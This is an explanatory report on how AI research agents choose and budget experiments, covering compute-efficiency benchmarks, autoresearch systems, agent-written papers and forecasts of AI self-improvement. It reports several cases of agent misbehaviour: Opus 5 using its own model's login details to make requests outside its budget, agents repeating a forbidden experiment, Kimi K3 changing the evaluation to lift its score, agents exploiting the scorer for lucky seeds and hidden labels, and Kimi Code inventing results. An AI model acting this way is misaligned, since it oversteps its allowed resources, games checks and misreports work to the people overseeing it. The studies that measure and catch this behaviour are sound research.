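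An agent that can see its budget can also try to get around it. In another attempt, Opus 5 found the login details for its own model, whose use didn't count towards the budget. It sent test requests to about 14 models and checked its balance before and after to confirm that they were free. A monitoring agent reported this, and the researchers stopped the attempt after 15 successful requests, worth about six cents.

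## What makes agents spend compute better?

Giving parallel agents different starting directions kept them from all trying the same ideas, and checking for bugs before starting compute-heavy experiments has prevented long wasted runs. Longer thinking, written predictions and records of past failures also look useful, but the evidence for them is weaker. Instructions alone are unreliable. An agent in the shadow evaluations stopped exploring early despite instructions to explore for longer, and an Amazon team's agent repeated a forbidden experiment at least six times.

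### More thinking between runs

A model in TasteVal can sit idle while its experiment runs. Jaffe and Sherburn built a variant of their scaffold in which the model must write 200,000 tokens, including its reasoning, before it can wait, unless the experiment finishes first. They tested it on six of the eight tasks with Opus 5.0, which was already at its maximum reasoning setting.

Opus 5.0 was 1.38 times as compute-efficient with the extra thinking as without it, and its total cost rose 53%. The 95% interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no effect. If the estimate is right, the gain from the extra thinking equals about 1.4 months of progress on the recent trend.

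At 1.38 times the efficiency, the model would reach its usual 40-hour score in 29 GPU hours. But if costs build up evenly during an attempt, those 29 hours would cost about 11% more than the usual 40 (1.53 divided by 1.38). Extra thinking therefore makes sense for a laboratory that is short of GPUs and has money to spare. It should be more worthwhile when each run needs many GPUs, because thinking about a run costs the same whatever the run's size.

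Switching models was a better use of money. The variant cost 42% more than Opus 5.5, but their compute multipliers were statistically indistinguishable.

In the transcripts, the model often predicted numerical results before they arrived, listed conditions for stopping a run, and read much more widely, which might be how the extra thinking helps. It cancelled an average of 3.4 experiments per attempt, compared with 1.25 for ordinary Opus 5.0 on the full set of tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test whether asking for predictions and stopping conditions would work as well without the 200,000 tokens.

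### Predictions that can't be changed later

The robot-navigation system in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, requires an agent to predict the result of every experiment. The researchers' earlier loop had drifted towards small refinements of its best configuration. In the new system, each experiment has a card with fixed fields, where an agent records before training why the experiment is worth running, what result it expects and what result would prove it wrong. Nobody can change these entries once the experiment is running, and the outcome is added to the same card.

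One experiment improved its score by 2.6 points, but the agents recorded the hypothesis as false because the prediction on the card was a gain of at least 3. Failed predictions also led to the best training method in the study. The robot was learning to avoid obstacles by copying a planner, and two attempts to improve the learner had failed. The agents analysed those failures and found that the planner never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million frames of demonstrations. They generated new demonstrations that included sidestepping and braking, and the robot's weighted success rate rose to 91%, 12 points above the starting policy.

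The study is weak evidence that the card itself helps. The researchers ran the system twice across 11 lines of research, once with a program that held one researcher's preferences and once without it. Neither version drifted, and both rejected about three quarters of their hypotheses, but both used the card, so comparing them doesn't show the card's effect. The system also had agents for reviewing code and analysing results, which could explain the improvement over the earlier loop.

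Cards save compute only if other agents learn from them. In the version without the preference program, agents on seven lines of research identified the same flaw in the demonstrations before any of them acted on it. Agents on three lines also ran a total of four experiments on the same braking reward. In the version with the program, news of a failure on one line reached another within a day, but scores were no better overall. A different person operated each version, which could explain some of the difference.

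### Remembering what failed

Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) report similar repetition in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, which describes a twelve-week project on Amazon's book recommendations. They ran more than 220 autoresearch experiments on two systems. One system finds books that customers are likely to buy next, and each of its experiments took 9 to 19 hours on multiple GPUs. The other sorts books into a hierarchy, and each of its experiments took 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU. An experiment on the first system cost about 760 times as much as one on the second.

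Both agents had a file of findings that carried over between sessions. In the cheaper system, the file included a note that training for 100 epochs caused overfitting and an instruction not to test it again. The agent kept testing it, reasoning that the circumstances had changed. The more expensive system lost about five experiments to repeated failures. Chandran and colleagues say the file made repeats less common, but they had no version without it for comparison.

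A ban on repeating experiments can also be too strict. A setting that failed before might work after the agent changes its data or architecture. A useful record would therefore include the reason an experiment failed, so that the agent can judge whether it still applies.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested memory in five agents on nine families of related tasks. Keeping code, hypotheses and procedures from earlier tasks improved average efficiency under a fixed budget. Only Sonnet 4.6 kept a substantial advantage under stricter controls, including comparisons of equal numbers of candidates, so storing experience and using it well seem to be separate skills.

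Memory may help more with running experiments than with choosing them. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes another system for recommendation research, in which agents write playbooks based on their operating experience. Over 31 iterations, the major fixes needed per iteration fell from 4.0 to 0.5. The study had no control group, so other improvements to the system may have contributed.

An agent can also use its memory to decide when a pilot run is worthwhile. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a library of lessons from earlier experiments (*Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*). Their agent runs a pilot only when the lessons aren't enough to make a decision. This improved its research results and reduced its use of the language model. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) points out that researchers rarely compare different kinds of memory within the same agent.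 This makes it hard to say which kind works best.

### Checking runs and redirecting the search

For the expensive Amazon system, Chandran and colleagues added two more agents. A code fixer rewrites each training script before the script runs. On first use it corrected 14 bugs, one of which would have run an eight-GPU job on a single GPU for more than ten hours. A critic steps in only when the best score has risen by less than 8% over five experiments, and suggests a different direction in a few sentences.

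The critic's most useful suggestion came after five experiments with shrinking gains. It identified the input data, not the model, as the problem and suggested using data on which books customers buy together. Over the next three experiments, recall, the share of cases in which the system's top six recommendations included the customer's next purchase, rose from 5.48% to 5.98%. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, repeated criticism led agents to narrow their claims without changing their approach. A critic may work better if it proposes a new direction while there is still time to test it.

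The table shows the best recall at each stage of the project.

| Set-up | Best recall |
|---|---|
| Hand-tuned by engineers | 3.79% |
| Agent changing settings and architecture | 3.73% |
| Agent rewriting the training code | 4.17% |
| With the code fixer | 5.48% |
| With the code fixer and critic | 6.90% |

These gains don't measure the effect of each added agent, because every stage built on the discoveries of the one before. The last figure is also the highest from 11 evaluation dates, which averaged 6.18%. If the 5.48% figure is typical of its stage, the gain in the last stage was about 0.7 percentage points, half the gain shown in the table.

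Checking code in advance is more useful when a failed run would waste more time. Technical failures affected 18% of the expensive system's experiments. If a check prevented half of these failures, and each would have wasted a whole run, it would save an average of 1.35 hours per 15-hour experiment, but less than three minutes per 30-minute experiment. For the cheaper system, the team let experiments fail and automatically restored the previous version.

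### The Agentic Scientist

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) combines planning, checks and shared memory in the successor to AI Scientist-v2. Several workers share a fixed number of research cycles. In each cycle, one agent reads the history and writes a hypothesis, a plan and a list of checks, but it can't run experiments. A second agent carries out the plan, with a limit on how many times it can test its code. A new program replaces the worker's best one only if it is valid and scores higher. Workers share their conclusions between cycles, and the system can clear old history so it doesn't bias later ideas.

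To see which parts helped, the researchers tested each set-up three times on a single task, improving the reinforcement learning of a Qwen mathematics model. Two workers reached about one worker's best score in less than half the time, but four workers brought no further improvement. Because two workers can run experiments at the same time, this saves elapsed time but not necessarily GPU hours. The researchers suggest that larger groups may pursue similar small improvements.

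Two workers progressed more slowly when they couldn't see each other's findings. The final best scores did not differ significantly with or without shared findings, but three attempts are too few to reliably detect a moderate effect.

Lange and colleagues conclude that reliable research depends on orchestration as well as the underlying model. They tested changes to parts of their system, but never compared it with an ordinary coding agent on the same budget. Their tests do show that the choice of model matters. Kimi K3 scored about as well as Opus 4.7 while cutting API costs by 75%. GPT-5.6 Sol followed its instructions so strictly that it never tuned settings after changing the algorithm, which held back its results.

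The list of checks also missed a serious problem, as any automatic check can when nobody thought to write down the relevant rule. In two of its three attempts, Kimi K3 changed how the model was evaluated, for example by taking a majority vote over several answers. This raised the score without improving the training method. The researchers found the changes by hand and excluded those results from the comparison.

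### Different starting directions

If parallel agents all think of the same idea, adding more of them wastes compute. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested a remedy with two teams of nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. They gave each agent in one team a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets, and assigned no directions to the other team. Agents in both teams could share findings and code with their teammates.

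The task was to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct labels. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The team of agents given different directions reached 0.97 after five days and 800 total agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the undirected agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. They still scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score.

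To measure duplication, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude sort the agents' ideas into 11 families of methods. They calculated the entropy of the mix at each point, which is 0 if all nine agents are working on the same family and about 3.2 bits if each is working on a different one. Entropy fell quickly in the undirected team, which concentrated on a few families such as self-training, where a model learns from its own labels. Assigning directions prevented this drop. By this measure it reduced duplication, although two agents working on different families could still run some of the same tests.

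The comparison has only one team per condition, and because teammates share findings, one agent's lucky discovery could improve the whole team's results. The agents could also submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked, and some used this to pick random seeds that scored well by chance or to work out the hidden labels. Anthropic says it disqualified the hacks it detected. When the researchers applied the best method to new datasets, it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, so a large part of the improvement was real. But one of the agents' methods produced no significant gain when tried on Claude Sonnet 4.

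In development tests by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents did better with vague directions than with detailed ones. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse. The ideas clustered around self-training, and agents spent compute on some they would otherwise have dropped after early results. Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow than without one. The workflow led them to start full training runs, whereas agents without it first tested their assumptions using little compute. The team didn't repeat these tests at full scale.

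In these tests, sharing results by copying every finding into each agent's workspace worked better than having agents search a remote database, because the agents could come across results they wouldn't have known to look for.

These findings seem to count against highly structured systems such as The Agentic Scientist. But experiment cards may avoid the problem, because requiring an agent to write down a prediction restricts it less than fixing the order of its work.

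*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) reports that improving how agents chose among their solutions made results more consistent but did less to raise the best scores, possibly because those solutions were too similar.

### Which remedies work at equal cost?

Most of these remedies use more tokens or more agents, so a fair test would give the simpler set-up the same total budget. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) matched the budget for model calls. A team of a planner, an executor and a critic succeeded 1.5 percentage points more often than a single agent, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.80). Even with two to three times the compute, the team only tied with the single agent. But the test counted completed tasks, and collaboration might help more in an open-ended search for the best score.

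*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) compared ways of organizing agents on a machine-learning task with a fixed budget. Subagents that reported to a main agent were stable and efficient but often kept adjusting a single setting. Teams whose members discussed changes before running them tried more ambitious combinations but failed more easily.

Several small teams may do better than one large team or many separate agents. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found this in a comparison that kept the number of agents the same. Suppose a laboratory has 12 agents and keeps only the best result. If results follow a bell curve, the best of 12 separate agents is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above a typical agent's result, while the best of three teams is only about 0.8 above a typical team's. Three teams of four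 therefore do better on average if teamwork raises the typical result by more than about 0.8 standard deviations, assuming the spread stays the same. The laboratory also needs a reliable way to tell which result is best.

Of the methods for improving research agents, giving them different starting directions comes closest to showing a gain at equal compute. It adds almost no compute, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared the two teams' progress over cumulative agent-hours. The research preference models also kept nearly all of their gain when Foster and colleagues counted the time spent thinking. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* fixed the budget for each task, but the agents with memory also benefited from compute spent on earlier tasks.

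Jaffe and Sherburn tested extra thinking with equal GPU hours but unequal spending. They also charted the best result from up to three attempts against total cost, but did not say whether thinking longer beats making another attempt. No one has compared the experiment cards, the Amazon team's added agents or The Agentic Scientist's overall design with a simpler agent at equal cost.

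## Does this skill carry over to research without a clear score?

The skill seems to carry over only in part. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four TasteVal tasks, the two models they tested lost at least half of their compute efficiency, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Agents do worse when nobody gives them a target at all. A study of 117 papers that agents wrote from start to finish found that about half had experiments too small to support their claims, and none was good enough for a leading conference. The newest models can design convincing studies in political economy, but they usually don't choose better questions than a leading human researcher does.

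### The dispute over "taste"

If running experiments efficiently is the core of research taste, TasteVal's results suggest that models' taste is improving very quickly. But TasteVal may only measure how fast a model can improve a number that somebody else chose, which would leave out most of what researchers mean by taste.

Jaffe and Sherburn's definition makes the second reading plausible because it measures experimental taste as compute efficiency. By that standard, even an ordinary tuning algorithm can have taste. In Ferreira and colleagues' comparison, the algorithm TPE found much better values for the same 14 settings than a language model did, but few researchers would say that TPE had better taste.

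But TPE could do this only because people had already listed the 14 settings and their ranges. TasteVal has no such list, so the Researcher has to think of the options, and the models that mostly ran sweeps did badly. A high compute multiplier is therefore evidence of more than tuning, even if it isn't evidence of every skill people call taste.

Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of the criticism. They say that their work leaves out the choice of problems and that the strongest submissions did not borrow from other fields in surprising ways. They write that progress might slow if further gains require deeper changes, such as new ideas. They also note that scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, so the models get quick feedback.

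The TasteVal researchers rated their tasks on METR's 16-factor scale of task messiness. The tasks averaged 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for METR's original software tasks. That makes TasteVal messier than many benchmarks of AI research, but the researchers assigned the rating themselves. They add that the messiness factors missing from their tasks, such as the lack of a clean measure of progress, are among the most important in frontier research.

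Whether the skill carries over depends partly on why models improved. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Companies can't use it as easily for decisions such as which research direction to take, where success is vague or takes a long time to show, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. If TasteVal scores rose because of this kind of training, the gains might not extend to research that can't be checked automatically. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the gains may instead be a by-product of better general ability, with companies not yet training models directly for experimental taste. In that case, the gains should carry over more easily.

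### Hiding the score

Frontier researchers rarely have a guide as reliable as TasteVal's validation score, and often have to build their own. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the model had no validation data, no validation scores and no access to the scoring code. They told the model that a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it, and tried to give it enough information that success wouldn't depend on a lucky guess.

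Opus 5.0 and Opus 4.5 attempted each of the four tasks six times. The table compares their compute multipliers with those from the ordinary versions of the same tasks.

| Model | Score visible | Score hidden | Share of multiplier kept | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% | 19–104% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% | 13–110% |

Neither drop is statistically significant, because both intervals include 100%, which would mean no loss. The intervals are wide because there are only four tasks. For example, if hiding the score cut a model's multiplier to a quarter on two tasks and made no difference on the other two, the geometric mean would fall by half. The researchers estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing four tasks at random from the four, allowing repeats. One draw in 16 would contain only the two unaffected tasks and show no loss, so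 the 95% interval would reach 100%.

The hidden-score multipliers are also a lower bound on how the models compare with experts, because the experts had the score and would probably need more compute without it. If hiding the score also halved the experts' efficiency, Opus 5.0's multiplier against them would be about 1.1, almost the same as with the score visible. If hiding it reduced their efficiency by only a tenth, the multiplier would be 0.6. Nobody has tested experts without the score, so we can't tell from this experiment whether models depend on a visible score more than people do. The lower bound is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for Opus 5.0's hidden-score multiplier runs from 0.23 to 1.34.

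Opus 5.0 was 8 times as compute-efficient as Opus 4.5 when the score was visible and about 9.5 times as efficient when it was hidden. This counts against the idea that newer models are better only at using a visible metric. Jaffe and Sherburn found no evidence of a different growth rate on the messy tasks, but a comparison of two models on four tasks could easily miss a real difference.

In almost every attempt, both models made up for the missing score by building their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data looked like and used similar public datasets. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and these test sets often predicted the real score poorly. A method can do well on a test set taken from the training data and still fail on data of a different kind. An agent that relies on a poor test set can use its whole compute budget on changes that don't improve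 the real score.

Even the messy tasks were more orderly than most research. Each had a fixed goal and a hidden score that determined which submission was best. Much research has no such score, so people have to judge whether a result is convincing and whether it matters.

### Work that people have to judge

METR's best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, comes mostly from tasks that a program can score. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR calculates it by giving the agent many tasks, fitting a curve that relates its success rate to human completion time, and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

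METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against applying these figures to ordinary work. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas real projects depend on context and other people. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks. In follow-up work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring. By May 2026, the tasks were also nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR described any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

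The November 2026 capability update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. The doubling time could also change if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks,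 which the analysis couldn't test.

In one of the judgment tasks in the November update, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing an evaluation takes some of the same skills as choosing experiments, because a good evaluation has to distinguish between possibilities that matter and give a result that people can trust. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

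These statements seem to conflict, but both could be true if the bar is a minimum standard, since an evaluation might be competent enough to pass and still not be worth running. In that case, the models have improved a great deal in a year but haven't yet produced anything METR would use. The size of the remaining gap between models and people also depends on how many human-designed evaluations would be useful, because many human proposals aren't worth running either.

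In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The task probably used the same collection of rated arguments that METR used when it tested Opus 5.5 before its release. The result is weaker evidence about research agents because rating an argument involves no experiments and no budget. Still, the task tests whether a model can judge quality when no measurement can determine the answer.

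METR (2026) had seen a similar contrast within a single model. In June 2026, it ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. An agent doesn't have to make these choices on a benchmark with a fixed score. However, METR described only one such open-ended task and released few details.

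Newsroom America reports, citing a November blog post from OpenAI, that the company's models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original collection. Because the tasks differed in both difficulty and checkability, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the lack of a clear score. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that trends on tasks of this kind will remain difficult to establish.

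### Complete papers without a target

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents even more freedom. Their set-up, ResearchArena, gives an agent only a field of computer science, such as operating-system design or privacy in machine learning. The agent has to find a question, plan and run experiments, and write and revise a paper. Short guidelines specify what to hand in at each stage but not what to study.

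The researchers tested three coding agents: Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (Kimi K2.5). Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 fields, producing 117 papers at about $9 each. An automatic reviewer scored each paper from the text alone. All three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files by hand.

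Judged on their text alone, Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 on a scale from 0 to 10, slightly above the 5.42 that the automatic reviewer gave to typical human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. But this reviewer could barely tell good human papers from bad ones. It would have accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR accepted and 52% of those that ICLR rejected. Since ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, the reviewer's approval raises the chance that a human paper is good enough to be accepted from 32% to only about 41%. Feedback this weak can't replace a missing score. The agents in the shadow evaluations made a similar mistake when they trusted the most lenient of their outside reviewers.

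The scores fell once reviewers could see the code and logs. In the table, "underpowered" means the experiments were too limited to support the claim, for example because the agent used one small dataset or one random seed when the comparison needed several. A plan is unfinished if the agent left out something it had promised, such as a comparison with an existing method. The last column counts papers whose reported results or settings didn't match the files.

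| Agent | Score from text alone | Score with code and logs | Underpowered | Unfinished plan | Doesn't match files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 26% | 18% | 31% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 41% | 21% | 5% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 82% | 33% | 77% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the agents' papers would get into a leading conference, mainly because the experiments were weak. Without a score to improve, the agents had to decide how much evidence was enough, and they often settled for too little. They also tended to compare their methods with older ones, even when their papers mentioned newer ones.

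The agents budgeted badly in different ways. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, an average of 13.2 per attempt, but worked for only 4.1 hours and invented many of its results. Codex planned 5.7 experiments and often described the work as a pilot or feasibility study. That description was honest, but Codex was submitting pilot runs as finished research. Claude Code planned 10.6 experiments, worked for 13 hours, and had the fewest underpowered papers and unfinished plans.

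All three models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. The study also didn't test human researchers on the same budget, and a person who had to produce a paper in 13 hours might also run too few experiments. The false results are harder to excuse, because a short deadline doesn't force anyone to report experiments they didn't run.

### Was compute the bottleneck?

Zhang and colleagues argue that more compute wouldn't solve the problem of agents running too few experiments. Their main study used a single A6000, a workstation GPU much slower than an H100. For the eight fields that need GPUs, they had Codex repeat the work on H100s, with three attempts in each field and a matched budget. Its average score from reviewers who could see the code and logs fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The researchers take this as confirmation that the limit was the agent's ability to design experiments.

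The test supports a narrower conclusion because it compares only 24 papers on each type of hardware. If review scores vary about as much as Codex's scores from the text alone, a difference of 0.25 is roughly one standard error, so the faster hardware could have had no effect or even helped a little. The paper also describes the faster machine as one H100 in one place and eight in another, so it is unclear how much extra compute Codex had.

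Codex was also the agent least likely to benefit from faster GPUs, because it planned the fewest experiments. An agent that plans six small experiments has little use for more speed unless it changes its plan. Claude Code and Kimi Code, which planned about twice as many, might have gained more. Compute may still have mattered, since 56% of papers in the GPU fields were underpowered, compared with 40% in the fields that needed only ordinary processors. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the broader scope of GPU research, but work of broader scope also needs more compute.

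Other evidence supports their conclusion, though. In InnovationEval, neither agent found a useful new method with 3,000 GPU hours, and the agents in the shadow evaluations left much of their model budget unspent. More compute seems to help an agent that has a score to improve and ideas to test, but it does little for one that doesn't recognize that its evidence is weak.

### Choosing the question

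Agents' research decisions are hard to evaluate when there is no agreed measure of a good decision. One approach is to compare them with the decisions of successful researchers. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) did this with 152 papers that ICLR had selected for talks. Agents were given research context comparable to what the human authors had, and they made 456 research attempts covering different stages of a project. They often failed to reach the authors' key decisions.

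A decision can differ from the paper's without being worse, since several methods might answer the same question. Comparing agents with published papers also gives them no credit for a better idea than the authors had. The result does suggest that the choices behind highly regarded papers aren't obvious from the background alone, at least to current agents.

SnyderBench, by Hall and Myers, tests research taste in political economy and allows a model to do better than the human. It is named after Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics and Hall's doctoral advisor. Nineteen OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, received summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Each model wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics, and more than 260 of the proposals were usable.

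Graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models and others were doctoral candidates in American politics who didn't know Snyder's work well. For each pair, they judged which design would answer its own research question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about something important if nobody already knew the answer.

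The models' research designs improved greatly. Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to suggest simple comparisons, such as between states that had adopted a policy and states that hadn't, which are unreliable because the states may differ in many other ways. Models from 2026 looked for natural experiments, in which some outside event or rule divides people or places almost at random. From January 2026 onwards, nearly all of the two companies' frontier models beat Snyder's published work on design.

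This is some of the best evidence that skill at designing studies extends beyond tasks with a numerical score, since graders had to read the designs to judge them. However, nobody carried out the proposed studies. A proposal can assume that the right data exist and that nothing goes wrong, whereas Snyder had to use the data he could get, in some cases decades ago. The models had also just read summaries of his methods. Running a few of the winning designs would show whether they work in practice.

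The models were much worse at choosing questions. Graders often found a model's question substantially less valuable than Snyder's, even when they liked the model's design. In a laboratory, this would mean using compute on a sound experiment whose result matters little, which is a kind of waste TasteVal can't detect.

The comparison may be unfair to the models because it compares their average question with questions from Snyder's papers, which were all highly cited. Most of a leading researcher's ideas never become well-known papers. A fairer comparison would include the ideas that Snyder considered and dropped.

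More fundamentally, the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that question quality may not be a meaningful concept in a field like politics, or that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. If so, models have no clear target to learn from. The AI safety researchers who graded proposals for Anthropic's TASTE also agreed only slightly more often than chance at first, though discussion increased their agreement.

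Random disagreement can't fully explain the models' poor results, because if graders chose at random, the models' questions would win about half the time. A clear preference for Snyder's questions means that graders shared some standard on average, even if they disagreed about particular pairs. This evidence would be more convincing if the preference were equally strong among the human graders, because AI graders may share biases that have little to do with importance.

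Hall and Myers say they would like to test the models against ideas that Snyder hasn't yet published. That would rule out models or graders having recognized his papers. But to find out whose questions were better, someone would have to run the studies and wait to see which results other researchers found useful.

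## How much would better choice of experiments speed up AI research?

If experiments limit progress, a laboratory that doubles its experimental taste gains as much as one that doubles its compute for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's growth rate into two existing models of AI progress. In one, the share of simulations in which better taste alone kept speeding up research rose from 51% to 88%. In the other, progress could sustain itself under a much wider range of assumptions when AI did all of the research than when a third of the spending still went to people. An outside assessment found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. The companies' headline figures don't show how much of any speed-up came from choosing experiments better.

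### Why taste works like extra compute

Finding a better training method takes labour to think of ideas and write code, and compute to run experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute. In this formula, doubling either one makes progress 1.41 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast.

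Taste multiplies the compute in this formula, so doubling it also makes progress 1.41 times as fast.

Choosing experiments well matters more if labour can't make up for a shortage of compute. Suppose a laboratory's GPUs can run 100 experiments a week and its researchers can write the code for 50. Agents that write code twice as fast would double its progress. But once agents can write 1,000 experiments a week, faster coding adds nothing, because the GPUs still run only 100. If 10 of those 100 are useful, the laboratory can still double its progress by choosing better, so that 20 are useful. Skill at choosing experiments would therefore remain valuable after agents had automated coding.

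Some researchers inside AI companies expect this kind of shortage. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five of them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much thinking in total. It concluded that compute for experiments would probably become a bottleneck. By contrast, Cotra's formula implies that 900 times the labour alone would still make software progress 30 times as fast.

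### Where the argument may fail

TasteVal measures serial compute, whereas AI companies run many experiments in parallel. If doubling the number of GPUs cut the time to a given score by only 30%, halving the time would take nearly four times as many GPUs. Doubling taste, which halves the time on the same hardware, would then save more time than doubling the cluster. Jaffe and Sherburn think the parallel multiplier is probably growing faster than the serial one, which would make their estimate of growth too low. However, a large cluster can also reduce the need to choose, because a laboratory that can test all 15 of its ideas at once gains nothing from ranking them first.

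Better taste also saves little compute on experiments that a company can't skip. Results from small models don't always predict how a method will work at full scale, so a company may have to test its best candidates in large runs. If such runs take 40% of its experimental compute, doubling taste halves only the other 60%. The company then needs 70% of its original compute, which is a multiplier of 1.43 instead of 2. Even perfect taste on the smaller experiments could not raise the multiplier above 2.5.

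The argument also leaves out the choice of research question. A company could halve the compute it needs to answer a question and still waste what it spends if the question is unimportant. In Hall and Myers's political economy test, models improved much more at designing studies than at choosing questions.

### From TasteVal to forecasts

Both forecasting models relate research ability to general capability, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared each AI model's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and has doubled every 4.6 points since (95% interval: 3.1 to 8.8). They assume the multiplier grows as fast per ECI point in research at leading AI companies as on TasteVal, and they call the results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

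This assumption is about how fast the multiplier grows, not how large it is. Hiding the score roughly halved the multipliers of the two models tested. If real research always halved the multiplier, agents would reach any given level one doubling later, a delay of only three months at the recent rate. Slower growth would have a much larger effect, and the hidden-score test was too small to rule it out.

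### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, from Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, forecasts when AI will automate research and how quickly it will improve afterwards. In this model, progress after coding is fully automated depends heavily on how fast research taste improves. Better taste speeds up research, which produces more capable models with better taste. A "taste-only singularity" occurs if this loop alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed come sooner than the last.

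The loop accelerates if taste improves faster than research gets harder. Suppose taste is the only thing speeding up research, and each step of 4.6 ECI points takes 1.7 times as much research as the step before. If taste doubles with each step, research goes twice as fast, so each step takes 85% as long as the last. If the first step took ten months, all further steps combined would take less than six years, however many there were, although some other limit would stop progress first. Now suppose taste doubles only every 8 points. Each 8-point step takes about 2.5 times as much research as the last, so even at twice the speed it takes about 26% longer, and progress slows.

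Jaffe and Sherburn replaced Kokotajlo's figure of about 8 points with their own estimate of 4.6. They kept his other settings from 16 August 2026 and ran 10,000 simulations.

| Result | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points per doubling of taste | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
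| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The change also depends on the assumptions that the growth rate since GPT-5.2 will continue throughout the forecast and that the parts of research taste TasteVal doesn't measure, such as problem selection, will improve just as quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn say their results are upper bounds if those parts improve more slowly.

A lack of improvement in problem selection could cancel the whole change. If problem selection makes up half of research taste, measured in doublings, and doesn't improve at all, research taste as a whole would double every 9.2 points. That is slower than Kokotajlo assumed, and it would make a taste-only singularity less likely than in his original forecast.

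Even without that problem, the evidence for a faster rate is limited. The interval around 4.6 extends to 8.8, so it includes Kokotajlo's own figure. The estimate also relies on models released since December 2025, and the pace of improvement may slow if further progress requires new ideas.

### The economics of recursive self-improvement

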